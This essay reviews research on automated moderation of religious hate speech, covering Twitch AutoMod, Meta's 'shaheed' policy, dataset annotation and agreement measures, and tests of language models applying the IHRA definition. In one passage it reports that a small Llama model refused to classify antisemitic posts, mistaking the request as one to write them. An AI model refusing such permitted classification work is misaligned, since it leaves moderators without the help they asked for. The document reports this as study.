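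Twitch's AutoMod caught only 22% of the hateful messages. In the two collections where the hate is mostly implied, it missed 93% and 94%. Its filter for race, ethnicity and religion caught 12.3% of the hateful messages in that area, and the audit gives no separate figure for religion. About 22% of the messages in that area never reached AutoMod, probably because an earlier blocklist stopped them, so Twitch as a whole misses less than AutoMod does.

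AutoMod relied heavily on slurs to detect offensive messages. The researchers took 110 offensive messages that it had missed and replaced the name of the group with a slur. AutoMod then blocked all of them.

AutoMod also blocked harmless uses of sensitive words. Twitch's rules allow some otherwise forbidden terms when people clearly use them in an empowering way or as endearments. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o write inoffensive sentences using 20 sensitive phrases, for instance to teach or to encourage. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest. These figures are a poor guide to ordinary chat, because every sentence contained a phrase likely to trigger the filter. Across the four main collections, AutoMod wrongly blocked about 16% of the harmless messages. But a rabbi who explains an antisemitic phrase on a live stream may be blocked at a rate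 closer to the higher figures.

AutoMod ignored the rest of the conversation. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages when Shukla and colleagues sent them alone, and the same 35 when they mixed in 100 harmless ones. They did not test whether it treats members of a community and outsiders differently, but a tool that ignores the surrounding messages is very unlikely to detect that everyone in a chat is Sikh.

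### Posts about experiences of racism

Lee, Gligoric and colleagues (2024), in *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online*, studied posts from a neighbourhood social network. Five widely used moderation algorithms, including recent language models, disproportionately flagged posts in which people described being targets of racism. Users also flagged these posts disproportionately, so relying on user reports would not avoid the problem. In a follow-up experiment, just witnessing such suppression negatively affected Black Americans. Presenting the platform's guidelines differently showed promise as a remedy.

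This study is about race, not religion. A Sikh man who describes how a stranger pulled at his turban and insulted him would use similar language, so platforms may well suppress his post too. But the study doesn't show how often this happens to people who report religious abuse, and the rate could differ between communities.

### The word "shaheed"

Meta's rule on the Arabic word "shaheed" affected religious vocabulary on a very large scale. The word is usually translated as "martyr", and extremists sometimes use it to glorify people who died carrying out attacks. But it can also mean "to bear witness", and it is a first name and, in some regions, a surname. People use it for those who die in accidents, while performing a religious duty or while serving their country, and for victims of violence or natural disasters. New Zealand's government used the plural for the people murdered in the Christchurch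 mosque attacks.

The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* (2024) answers Meta's request for advice on the word. Meta's policy on dangerous organisations treated "shaheed" as praise whenever it referred to a person on the company's list of dangerous individuals. Meta removed posts that used the word this way, even in news reports or neutral discussion, and gave the users who posted them severe strikes. Meta said the word probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

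Under this rule, Meta would remove a complaint about the state of a road if the road was named after a listed man and the name included "shaheed". The rule also made mistakes more likely in posts it was never meant to cover. A family might call a murdered relative "shaheed" and condemn the listed men who killed him, and a reviewer or classifier could easily think the word referred to the killers.

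The Board recommended that Meta stop presuming that the word is praise. Meta should remove a post that calls a listed person "shaheed" only if it breaks another rule or contains one of three signals of violence:

- a picture of a weapon
- a statement that someone intends to use or carry a weapon, or a call to do so
- a reference to an attack on Meta's list

Even then, Meta should allow news reports, neutral discussion and condemnation.

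Researchers working for the Board reviewed more than 12,000 public posts with the word after the Hamas attacks of October 2023. Only two supported Hamas, and nearly all the others described Palestinian casualties. As in the case about "From the river to the sea", the researchers could not see posts that Meta had already removed, so the true share of posts supporting Hamas may have been higher.

Critics feared that a looser rule would help terrorists. CyberWell's *Shaheed* (2024) warned that the change might promote violent content, and urged Meta to put more resources into enforcing its ban on glorifying violence. The Oversight Board acknowledged individual cases that link a wish for martyrdom to violent acts, but knew of no research showing that using the word "shaheed" increases violence. The new rule will miss some praise for attackers. For example, the post about Yusuf could stay up even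 if he died attacking a bus, as long as it mentioned neither the attack nor a weapon.

Meta had proposed six signals, so it tested on real posts whether three would be enough. According to Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024), the three signals captured the most potentially harmful content, and in July 2024 the company agreed to adopt the recommendation in full. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025) states that this effectively ended the blanket ban on the word "shaheed". The daily number of posts containing the word that had more than 50,000 views was 19.5% higher from October 2024 to April 2025 than from March to August 2024.

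The rule change may explain only part of this increase, because the war in Lebanon escalated between the two periods. The figure also does not show how many of the additional posts praised attackers. Meta declined to publish its classifiers' accuracy for each language. Those data would have helped outsiders check whether Meta now wrongly removes fewer posts by Arabic speakers.

### Should systems use the speaker's identity?

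Applying the new "shaheed" rule requires the rest of the post but no information about the writer. A more ambitious proposal is to give the system the writer's identity, or account details that may reveal it.

People's judgements change greatly when they know who is speaking, but software may not use this information well. Dorn and colleagues told three language models that a member of the insulted group had written a post. This barely changed LLaMA 2's F1 score for harmful posts, which went from 0.31 to 0.30. Four worked examples with explanations raised it to 0.53. GPT-3.5 also did best with the examples, while Mistral did worse. Even when the text itself showed that the author was a member, for instance through the word "us", at best 19% of the posts the models flagged were harmful. All three models are now old, and newer ones may use such clues better.

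Platforms rarely know an author's identity for certain, but they can read the short biography on an account. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect reclaimed LGBTQ slurs in Italian and Spanish posts, with and without account biographies. Of the 24 systems that can be compared directly, 15 did worse with the biographies. The largest gain in F1 score was about 0.03 and the largest loss was 0.15. Some teams blamed uninformative biographies, such as "Music lover" or "Madrid".

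In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) trained a model to predict from a post and its user's biography whether the user had ties to the LGBTQ community. Its predictions matched another language model's guesses 75% of the time in Italian and 79% in Spanish, but were not checked against users' real identities. Adding the model to their system did not improve detection of reclaimed slurs. They also note that members of a community sometimes criticise it, so correctly identifying a user as a member would not settle what a post means.

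Guessing religion in this way could produce many errors. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 users are Muslim and that a system guesses correctly for 79% of Muslims and 79% of everyone else. It would identify about 40 of the Muslims but also label about 200 other people as Muslim, so about five in six of the people it labeled Muslim would be mislabeled.

Accurate guesses could be more dangerous. If a list of users' inferred religions leaked or a government demanded it, it could expose a convert whose family does not know, or an Ahmadi in Pakistan. European data protection law specially protects information about religious belief for this kind of reason. Tedeschini and Fasulo name privacy, consent, stereotyping and misclassification as risks of profiling users, even though they used their labels only for training.

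It is also easy to pretend to belong to a religious community. If a system were more lenient toward Jews who talk about Jews, an antisemite could put a Star of David in his biography and begin each post with "As a Jew". Such a rule could protect impostors better than the people it was meant for, because ex-Muslims and others who keep their identity secret for their own safety would get no benefit.

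Few tests have examined these concerns for religion. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) reports one that varied the identity of the judge instead of the speaker. When the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash was told to judge as a Muslim in a test on hatred of Muslims, it wrongly flagged 5.1% of the harmless texts and missed 58.6% of the hateful ones. When told to judge as a Jew in a similar test on hatred of Jews, it wrongly flagged 8.6% and missed 60.2%. These personas identified hate more accurately than outsider personas did, but the test cannot show whether giving a system the author's religion would improve its judgment of a post.

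Other methods require less personal information. *Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection* (2022) proposes checking whether a text is about its own author and, if so, overriding a hate speech verdict. This suits posts in which people apply a reclaimed insult to themselves. It would be less reliable for the temple post, which is mostly about a committee. A hostile writer could also exploit it by adding a few words about themselves.

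A platform can also let users explain a post after removing it. According to the Oversight Board, Meta now lets users add context when they appeal against a hate speech decision. The author of the temple post could tell a reviewer that she is a Hindu writing about her own temple, and Meta would not have to guess the religion of its other users. However, users could lie, and the option helps only those who appeal, and only if someone reads their explanation.

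## Who decides what counts as hostile

An error rate compares a system's output with labels that people gave to the same posts, a process called annotation. Whoever decides the labels therefore also decides what counts as an error. If annotators label the Taliban post hostile, flagging it counts as correct and leaving it alone counts as missing hate.

### From raw posts to a final label

Researchers first have to choose the posts. At the rate Tonneau and colleagues found on Twitter, 5,000 random tweets would include only about 15 hateful ones. Most teams therefore search for words such as "Jews" or "Muslim", and miss hostility that doesn't use them. In *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) tried to depend less on keywords when they collected 10,000 Persian tweets. For each year from 2013 to 2022, they took 500 tweets at random and 500 by an existing hate classifier's score, 50 from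 each tenth of the scale.

Researchers then write guidelines. They can ask annotators for their own opinion or tell them to apply a rule even when they disagree with it, which is called the prescriptive approach. *HateDay* (2024), a dataset of tweets from a single day, is prescriptive. It had three annotators for each language or country, and each labelled 100 practice posts first. A strict rule makes labels more consistent, but whoever writes it makes most of the contested decisions before anyone reads a post.

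Two or more people then label each post separately. When they disagree, the researchers can take the majority label, have the annotators discuss the post, defer to an expert or drop the post. Many published datasets give only one final label per post, so a post that three out of three annotators called hostile looks the same as one that only two out of three did.

### High agreement can hide a dispute

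All three annotators in *HateDay* agreed on 93.4% of the tweets. But hateful tweets are so rare that people who marked nearly everything harmless without reading it would also agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two annotators, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would agree if each assigned labels at random while keeping their usual share of "hostile" labels. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" and values up to 0.20 are "slight". Fleiss' kappa is a related measure for three or more annotators.

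Suppose two annotators label 1,000 invented posts, of which 100 criticise a government:

| | Both say hostile | Only the first does | Only the second does | Neither does | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts criticising a government | 5 | 25 | 5 | 65 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Other posts | 90 | 10 | 10 | 790 | 98% | 0.89 |
| All posts | 95 | 35 | 15 | 855 | 95% | 0.76 |

The first annotator called 30 of the 100 government posts hostile and the second called 10. By chance, both would call 3% of the posts hostile (0.30 × 0.10) and 63% not hostile (0.70 × 0.90), so they would agree on 66%. They actually agreed on 70%, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) = 0.12.

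The two annotators barely agree about which attacks on a government are hostile. Training a classifier on the first annotator's labels would give it three times as many hostile examples of this kind as training it on the second's. Researchers who published only the bottom row could still truthfully call the agreement substantial.

For *Detecting Anti-Jewish Messages on Social Media* (2021), Jikeli, Awasthi and colleagues had pairs of trained annotators label the same tweets. On tweets from early 2020 that contained the word "Israel", one pair agreed 94.4% of the time, but their kappa was −0.01. One annotator called 17 tweets (5.0%) antisemitic and the other called 2 (0.4%). They disagreed on 19 tweets, so they never both called the same tweet antisemitic.

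Jikeli and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the rarity of antisemitic tweets in this sample. They point to another measure, Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by rarity and came to 0.94. They are right that kappa is unstable here, since agreement on just two tweets would have raised it to about 0.2. But AC1 is high mainly because the pair agreed about hundreds of harmless tweets, so it is little help in judging whether they could agree on which tweets about Israel are antisemitic.

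### The Indiana dataset of tweets about Jews and Israel

That project has become one of the most carefully labelled datasets on hostility toward a single religious community. The current version, the Institute for the Study of Contemporary Antisemitism's *Antisemitism on Twitter* (2024), contains 11,311 tweets from January 2019 to April 2023, of which 1,953 (17%) are antisemitic under the IHRA definition.

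| Search word | Tweets | Labelled antisemitic |
|---|---|---|
| "Jews" | 6,365 | 725 (11%) |
| "Israel" | 4,134 | 664 (16%) |
| "ZioNazi" and variants | 529 | 467 (88%) |
| An old slur for Jews | 283 | 97 (34%) |

Only a third of the tweets with the slur are antisemitic, partly because many people who wrote it were condemning its use.

In *Antisemitic Messages?* (Jikeli, Karali and colleagues, 2023), two annotators rated every tweet on a five-step scale from "confident antisemitic" to "confident not antisemitic". Each had taken a course on antisemitism or done research on it. The team had divided the IHRA text into twelve paragraphs, and annotators who called a tweet antisemitic had to name the paragraph that applied. If none did, they had to label the tweet not antisemitic. They could tick a box to record disagreement with the definition, either because it excluded a tweet they considered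 antisemitic or because it covered one they did not. *Annotating Antisemitic Online Content* (2019), which set out the original guideline, explains that this option might reduce personal bias.

The box is a good idea because it lets annotators record their own views separately from the label. But the published file has no column for it, so researchers can't tell which "antisemitic" labels the annotators themselves thought unfair.

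Before discussion, agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.66 overall for the 2023 version. For the 2021 version, it ranged from 0.41 to 0.83 in samples with the word "Jews", was above 0.8 for "ZioNazi", and was 0.56 in the second "Israel" sample. Each pair of annotators then discussed every tweet on which they differed. Many disagreements were slips caused by tiredness or an unfamiliar news story, and almost all were resolved. The team dropped the tweets still in dispute, of which there were only two in 2021. Agreement after discussion is weaker evidence than agreement before it, since one annotator may simply have been more persuasive.

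Nobody appears to have relabelled these tweets under the Jerusalem Declaration, but the paragraphs that annotators chose give a rough idea of how much the choice of definition matters. In the samples from 2019 and 2020, where both annotators chose the same paragraph, 68% of the antisemitic "Israel" tweets fell under the paragraph on denying Jews self-determination, and 93% of the "ZioNazi" tweets fell under the paragraph on comparing Israel to the Nazis. The Jerusalem Declaration treats both kinds of statement more leniently. If those shares held for the whole dataset, nearly 900 of the 1,953 antisemitic labels would be open to challenge. Many of those tweets would probably still be labelled antisemitic, because a tweet that denies Israel's right to exist may also contain the claim that Jews control the banks.

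Wiedemann and Wehrend (2026), in *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media*, used the IHRA definition for their labels because the Jerusalem definition often depends on context and the speaker's intention, which usually can't be seen in the data. That is a fair practical reason, but it doesn't make the IHRA definition more accurate. Halevy and colleagues used only cases that both definitions cover, so their labels are less controversial but can't be used to test how a system handles disputed cases.

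### What the annotators saw and the model did not

The Indiana annotators worked with live tweets. When unsure, they could open the thread, pictures, links and replies, look up the author, and search for what else that person had written. The published file contains the text, username, date, search word and final label.

Suppose somebody posts "Israel in one picture" above a cartoon of a spider with a Star of David on its back, gripping the globe. The annotators see the cartoon and label the tweet antisemitic. If a model receives only the four words and classifies the tweet as "not antisemitic", that counts as a miss, even though nothing in its input shows what the cartoon depicts. A model can also make the opposite error, flagging an ugly sentence as hateful when the sentence is a quotation from the post above it.

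Scores on such data therefore depend both on how well a model judges the text and on how often the text is enough to judge by, so they don't show that people judge antisemitism better than models do. They are more useful for comparing models, which all lack the same information, though a model that readily guesses from usernames may gain an unfair advantage. A fairer test would have annotators label each tweet twice, first from the text alone and then with all the context available. Researchers could score text-only models against the first set of labels, and the difference between the two sets would show how much a platform loses by giving its classifier only the text.

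Wiedemann and Wehrend also gave models the name and handle of the account. A report of an attack on a synagogue is unlikely to be an endorsement if it comes from the *Jüdische Allgemeine*, a German Jewish weekly. They describe the reduction in false positives as drastic, but their average scores changed less than that suggests. Llama 3.3's precision rose from 0.68 to 0.72, while that of the best model, Gemma 4, fell from 0.87 to 0.86 as it found slightly more of the antisemitic posts.

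### Islam, Muslims and the cost of two words

In *Detecting weak and strong Islamophobic hate speech on social media*, Vidgen and Yasseri (2018) defined Islamophobia as content that expresses "indiscriminate negativity against Islam or Muslims" and sorted tweets into three classes. Strong Islamophobia is explicitly negative about all Muslims, for example calling them barbarians. Weak Islamophobia is either mildly negative about all Muslims or explicitly negative about some of them. All other tweets are classed as "none".

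The general definition covers Islam itself, but the definitions of "weak" and "strong" mention only Muslims, so an annotator has no clear class for "Islam is a cruel religion". The weak class also covers sharing news of a terrorist attack in a way that stresses that the attacker was Muslim, so if a reporter and an agitator shared the same headline, an annotator could tell them apart only by emphasis.

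Three experts on British politics and prejudice labelled 4,000 tweets as containing no, weak or strong Islamophobia. They agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84. Agreement was highest for "strong" (0.91) and lowest for "weak" (0.74). The majority label was "none" for 3,106 tweets, "weak" for 484 and "strong" for 410. Vidgen and Yasseri discarded most of the "none" tweets to balance the classes, then trained a classifier on the remaining 1,341 tweets.

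They then ran the classifier on 109,488 tweets from 45 far-right accounts and had the same annotators check 100 tweets from each predicted class. It classified 77% of the checked tweets correctly. Of the 100 it labelled strongly Islamophobic, 4 were harmless and 23 were weakly Islamophobic. Of the 100 it labelled weakly Islamophobic, 22 were harmless. It assigned 51,858 tweets to the two Islamophobic classes, so at these rates about 8,700 of them were harmless. That may be tolerable for measuring trends on the far right, but a platform that removed everything in both classes would take down many harmless tweets, mostly from the weak class.

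Aldreabi and Blackburn (2023), in *Enhancing Automated Hate Speech Detection*, tested the effect of removing the words "Islam or" from that definition. They had the same 2,000 Reddit comments labelled under both versions. They read the original definition broadly and counted criticism of Islam's history or teachings as Islamophobic, although such criticism need not be indiscriminate. They then trained a classifier on each set of labels and applied both classifiers to 200,000 comments.

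| | "Islam or Muslims" | "Muslims" only |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled Islamophobic, of 2,000 | 1,022 | 520 |
| Kappa | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Flagged, of 200,000 | 51,492 | 49,383 |
| Flagged on a forum for ex-Muslims | 4,284 | 2,997 |
| Flagged on a forum for religious debate | 373 | 89 |

Removing two words from the annotators' rule halved the number of comments they labelled Islamophobic, yet they agreed with each other almost perfectly under both versions. Kappa measures how consistently people apply a rule, so it can be high even when the rule is a bad one.

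The classifiers differed much less than the labels, with one flagging only 4% fewer comments than the other in the larger collection. One likely reason is that Aldreabi and Blackburn discarded about half of the harmless comments before training, which raised the Islamophobic share under the narrower definition from 26% to 42%. A classifier trained this way will overestimate how common hostility is.

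Most of the drop in flags was in forums where people argue with religion. Forums for ex-Muslims, atheists, gay men and religious debate accounted for 1,958 of the overall drop of 2,109. The counts don't show how many of the dropped flags had been mistakes, and ex-Muslims can be hostile to Muslims too. Still, whoever wrote "Islam or" into a guideline also decided how much ex-Muslims may say about the religion they left.

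Aldreabi, Chhangani and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Inclusivity*, used separate labels for general discussion of Islam and Muslims, criticism of Islamic teachings and figures, and comments against Muslims. They found that users engage with the three in distinct ways. These labels are more useful to a platform than a scale that grades hostility by strength, because a moderator can act on comments against Muslims and leave criticism of teachings alone. Posts that name a doctrine but attack people remain difficult. An annotator may read "Islam is a disease, and this town needs a cure" as criticism of a teaching, and labeling such posts that way trains the classifier to allow them.

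### A Persian dataset and the clergy

Annotators of Persian posts often have to decide whether an insult to Iran's ruling clergy targets a religion or a government. Three Iranian women with graduate degrees labelled the tweets in Bokaei and colleagues' ParsHate dataset, following a written guideline. They labelled 31% of the tweets as hateful and recorded the target of each hateful tweet. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.69 on whether a tweet was hateful and 0.60 on its target.

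The guideline describes religious hate as hatred of people for their beliefs or affiliation. Its example is a tweet complaining that the clergy forbid statues but allow them for "their own criminals", and so "truly do worship false idols". Annotators must record the target as Islam. But the writer attacks clerics for breaking their own rule and says nothing demeaning about ordinary believers. A devout Muslim could make the same complaint.

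Criticism of the government itself also counts as hate, under "politics", because the definition protects political groups as well as religious ones. In one example, the writer asks readers whether they hear "our children's voices" from Evin, a Tehran prison, and warns that Iran will not survive another year of the regime. In another, the writer only hopes that "November 2019", a reference to the state's violent suppression of protests, will not happen again to young people. About 2,400 of the hateful tweets (76%) have political targets, and about 200 (6%) have religious ones.

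A classifier trained on the hateful label would therefore learn mainly to recognise anger at politicians and the state. A platform that used it to find hate speech in Persian could remove posts by protesters and mourners while reporting good accuracy. Using only the religious label would reduce the damage, but the classifier might then treat contempt for clerics as contempt for Islam, and a clerical government might want its critics to be seen the same way.

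Models already have trouble separating political targets from religious ones. One tweet warned the "sycophants of the Supreme Leader" that they would have to answer for their conduct. The annotators recorded a political target, while GPT-5 chose religion. That is hard to call a plain error, because the leader holds both political and religious authority. Across the test, GPT-5 found 81% of the tweets with a religious target, but only 14.5% of the tweets it assigned to religion belonged there. A version of Llama 3 trained on the dataset was right 65% of the time but found only a third of the tweets with a religious target.

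The annotators did not treat all criticism as hate. For example, they did not label a sarcastic joke about the nuclear deal as hateful. Some of the tweets they did label hateful are vicious, such as one in which the writer asks "mullahs" what colour of rope they would like. Bokaei and colleagues also release the data for research only. The data would be much safer to reuse if it had a separate category for clerics as holders of power, since annotators could then distinguish a complaint about a ruler's hypocrisy from an attack on people who pray.

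### Annotators' own religion and politics

*Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) compares how people with different social traits label hate against different targets. For example, transgender women were especially sensitive to hate against gay, lesbian and bisexual people, and atheists underestimated hate against people with impaired hearing or sight. For some pairings of annotators and targets, people disagreed a lot, but their differences cancelled out and left no overall bias.

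More worryingly, annotators can agree because they share a bias. Three annotators who support India's governing party could all label criticism of Hindutva as hostile to Hindus, and their perfect agreement (a kappa of 1) would conceal the bias. Chance and colleagues cite evidence that a model's performance varies with the first language, age and education of the people who labelled its training data, and a finding that datasets disproportionately reflect the views of white, Western, college-educated people.

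None of this shows how Hindus and Muslims label posts about each other, or how a government's supporters and opponents label attacks on it. Few datasets include the information needed to find out. Jikeli and colleagues say their annotators had different religions but do not break the labels down by religion. Bokaei and colleagues report their annotators' age, sex and education but not their faith or politics, although three quarters of the hate in their dataset is political.

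Training does not remove individual differences. The two people who labelled 5.0% and 0.4% of the "Israel" tweets as antisemitic used the same definition and had similar training. Their politics may have differed, or one of them may have been more cautious.

### Ways to settle a disagreement

Almost any group of annotators would give the vermin post the same label. How researchers settle disagreements matters for posts like the Taliban one, where reasonable annotators may disagree or one may know something the others don't.

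A majority vote is easy to apply and works well against carelessness. If three annotators are each right about 80% of posts and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 90%. But annotators often make the same mistakes, especially when a post alludes to something obscure, and the one person who understands it can be outvoted. In ParsHate, annotators agreed least on hate expressed through historical or cultural references, mainly because some recognised the allusion and others did not.

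Experts are more likely to recognise the allusion. Undergraduates labelled four of the Indiana samples for a class, and in each sample at most 46% of the tweets they called antisemitic were antisemitic according to the final labels. For the experts before discussion, the figure was at least 76%. The comparison favours the experts because they produced the final labels, but the students also seem to have mistaken tweets condemning antisemitism for antisemitic ones.

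Expert labelling takes a lot of time and concentrates authority in very few people. Jikeli and colleagues found that annotators could rarely label more than 100 tweets a day before quality suffered, so two labels for each of 11,311 tweets would take at least 226 working days. Wiedemann and Wehrend tested their models against 803 posts labelled by a single expert, a master's student in antisemitism research. A second student, from computational linguistics, checked about half and disagreed on roughly one in seven. The expert's label stood every time, so the study's scores measure how closely a model matches one well-informed person's judgment. The two students agreed much less about the kind of antisemitism involved, with a kappa above 0.4 for only 16 of 26 categories.

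Researchers can instead ask the people whom the posts are about. A Sikh reader may know at once that a joke about midday mocks Sikhs, and a Jewish reader may recognise the threat in a remark about bankers. But it is hard to decide who speaks for the group. Members often disagree, as Chance and colleagues found with slurs. An Afghan Muslim woman who fled the Taliban and a Muslim who admires them may judge a post criticising the Taliban differently. Recruitment also tends to favour the most involved members. One European survey of Jews over-represented people affiliated with Jewish organisations and probably reached too few secular Jews. When posts criticise a government, more than one group may have a stake in how they are labelled. A Palestinian has as much reason as an Israeli to care how a platform labels posts about Gaza.

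The remaining option is to record the disagreement. If four of ten annotators call a post hostile, the dataset records 0.4 instead of "not hostile", and a classifier can learn to predict that share. A platform could then send divisive posts to people and leave the rest to software. This is probably the best choice for posts about religion and government, because it shows where people disagree, which a single label hides. However, it needs many annotators per post, since three can produce only four different shares, and it doesn't correct for a biased choice of annotators. The platform must also still decide whether to remove a post that splits readers four to six.

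## Language models that judge by a written policy

A platform can give a language model a written rule, whereas a trained classifier learns only from labels. The platform could state in one sentence that criticism of a government is allowed and attacks on believers are not. A model that applied this rule correctly would leave up the Taliban post and flag the Zionist post without needing any labelled examples.

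The most detailed tests of this idea concern antisemitism and used models released in 2024 and 2025. Current models are much more capable and would probably make fewer errors, but the results still show which kinds of post are hard to classify and how much the wording of the rule affects the models' decisions.

### The IHRA definition as an instruction

Patel and colleagues gave eight open models the IHRA definition as their policy and had them judge the tweets in the Indiana dataset, which experts had labelled under the same definition. The models were released between July 2024 and March 2025 by Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen.

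The simplest prompt asked whether a tweet was antisemitic without defining the word. Others added IHRA's core definition, then its full text with the eleven examples, and then the phrase "Let's think step by step". The last prompt kept the full text and took the model through five steps that imitate a careful annotator:

1. Break the post into parts and explain what each one conveys.
2. Decide whether it is sarcasm, criticism, a quotation, news, coded language or something ambiguous.
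3. Check whether the writer is promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it.
4. Compare the post with the IHRA definition and its examples.
5. Decide whether the writer's stance towards Jews is favourable.

The best model was the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from July 2024. Its F1 score for antisemitic tweets on the whole dataset was 0.66 with the five steps and a majority vote over 30 runs for each tweet, and 0.57 with the full definition but no steps. Two mid-sized models from early 2025, Mistral 24B and QwQ 32B, reached 0.58 with the steps. The smallest Llama model gained the most from the steps, scoring 0.13 higher with them than with the prompt "Let's think step by step".

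On an earlier version of the dataset, with 6,941 tweets, about a third of the large Llama model's flags were wrong (a precision of 0.68), and it missed more than a fifth of the antisemitic tweets (a recall of 0.78). Its F1 score of 0.73 was still slightly better than the 0.70 of a GPT-3.5 model that another team had trained on about 22,000 labelled texts, so a written policy and five questions did as well as an expensive set of labels. Running the model 30 times per tweet made little difference, since a single run gave an F1 score of 0.72.

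Newer models seem to do better at similar work, as Gemma 4 did in the German study by Wiedemann and Wehrend.

Some of the eight models often failed to give a usable answer. Gemma 3 12B did so for about 15% of the posts, usually by replying that a post was ambiguous or needed more context. These replies counted as failures because the test allowed only yes or no, but for a post like "I hate Islam" such a reply may be the most accurate one, and a platform could use it to send the post to a person. The smallest Llama model sometimes refused because it treated the request to classify an antisemitic post as a request to write one. The five steps cut its refusals to 0.07%.

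### Why more of the definition did not always help

IHRA's examples helped most of the models, as one would expect given that its core definition decides very few cases. But the smallest Llama model and Mistral 24B did worse with the examples than with the core definition alone. When Patel and colleagues prompted every model to define antisemitism, the answers from these two did not mention IHRA, perhaps because its text appeared less often in their training data.

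If that is the reason, a policy in the prompt works partly by pointing a model to something it learned in training. That would be a problem for a platform with an unusual rule of its own, such as Meta's rule on "Zionist", which the model may not have learned. The evidence is thin, however, because the DeepSeek model did not mention IHRA either, and it improved with the examples.

The researchers also removed the five steps one at a time. The models did worse without each of three questions: the one about sarcasm, quotation and criticism, the one about promoting antisemitism or raising awareness, and the one about the writer's stance. Removing step 4, the only step that told the model to apply the definition, may have improved most models' scores. This suggests that much of the gain came from asking what the writer was doing, and less from reading the rule more closely. It does not show that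 models judge better without a policy, because the full IHRA text stayed in the prompt throughout.

Step 5 helped in this test but could cause errors elsewhere. The IHRA definition does not require anyone to be favourable to Jews. A post about a synagogue's parking problems is neither favourable nor hostile, and a model forced to choose between the two might choose wrongly.

### The posts that all eight models got wrong

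All eight models gave the same wrong answer for 260 of 8,555 tweets, about 3%, even with the five steps. Two of the researchers sorted these tweets by type:

| Type of post | Share of the 260 |
|---|---|
| Offensive tone or language, or stereotypes | 28% |
| Quotations and news reports | 25% |
| Opinions | 21% |
| Typing errors and unrelated topics | 8% |
| Sarcasm | 6% |
| Religious belief | 6% |

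Most false positives were in the first group. One tweet read "Weapons made in Israel are used for genocide, for ethnic cleansing". It accuses a state's arms industry and, as Patel and colleagues point out, contains no antisemitic stereotype. All eight models flagged it, even though the policy in the prompt included IHRA's sentence permitting ordinary criticism of Israel.

Most false negatives were quotations or news reports. The older classifiers made the opposite error with the condemnations in HateCheck, which they wrongly flagged. The prompt may have contributed to the false negatives, since steps 2 and 3 encourage looking for an innocent purpose, which could lead the model to miss a hostile post that looks like news.

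Some labels may also be wrong. One of the supposed misses was a tweet saying that the broadcaster France 24 had fired a Palestinian journalist for supporting her people's cause and exposing Israel's crimes. Nothing in those words attacks Jews, and many readers would classify the tweet as the eight models did. The label may be based on the linked page, which the models could not see. For some other misses, the models' output included requests for more context, and the researchers agreed that it was needed.

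Even with a written policy, the models still reacted to single words, and their explanations show where the reasoning went wrong. In one tweet, the writer mocked conspiracy theorists by pretending to be shocked that George Soros, the Jewish financier, might not control all Jews. The large Llama model recognised the sarcasm at step 2, but at step 4 it matched Soros's name to IHRA's example about Jewish power and labelled the tweet antisemitic. In another tweet, a typing error had turned "likes" into a slur for Jews. The model noted that the post did not target Jews or Israel but flagged it because of the slur. The models also flagged a baseball fan's post about being sorry to have missed an event for the player Kiké Hernández.

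Someone who appeals against a removal may find such an explanation convincing because it is fluent and refers to the rule, but another model would probably give a different one. Patel and colleagues measured how much the models' explanations differed in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model's average distance from the others was 0.11 to 0.20 with the full definition alone, and 0.17 to 0.38 with the five steps.

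### Definitions and harmless events

Adding definitions can also increase false positives. Halevy and colleagues asked two 2024 models whether events described in short reports were antisemitic. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop.

The real incidents came from the AMCHA Initiative, which monitors antisemitism on American campuses, and the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which records it across the United States. To create the harmless events, one of the researchers wrote 12 phrases, such as "Jewish folk dance class" and "Passover seder" (a ritual holiday meal), and gave each a date. GPT-4o then turned them into short news articles set at universities and in towns across the country.

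In one version of the prompt, the researchers included a one-sentence definition of antisemitism as hostility, prejudice or discrimination against Jews, with a short description of each category. The table gives the share of reports that each model called antisemitic:

| | GPT-4o, no definitions | GPT-4o, definitions | Llama, no definitions | Llama, definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMCHA incidents | 93.58% | 93.76% | 99.71% | 99.91% |
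| ADL incidents | 97.63% | 90.78% | 98.39% | 98.45% |
| Harmless invented events | 0% | 0% | 1.56% | 13.36% |

The same definitions had opposite effects on the two models. The Llama model flagged more than eight times as many harmless events as before, while GPT-4o missed almost four times as many of the ADL's incidents. A prompt full of assaults, swastikas and threats may bias a small model toward flagging. A platform that edits its policy needs to measure both false flags and missed incidents again on the model it uses.

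GPT-4o's perfect score on the harmless events is weak evidence that it can distinguish political criticism from hate. It wrote the articles itself, when asked for objective news. More importantly, an article about a Passover meal contains no accusations, whereas political criticism does, often harsh ones. A model can pass this test if it classifies Jews eating or dancing together as harmless. To test how it handles criticism, the harmless events would have to include a student vote to condemn the blockade of Gaza, or a rabbi's speech against the war.

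The real incidents do not include such cases either, because Halevy and colleagues dropped those that AMCHA had labelled only as demonising Israel, denying Jews self-determination or promoting a boycott. The test therefore includes clear hostility and harmless activities such as dance classes, but no borderline cases.

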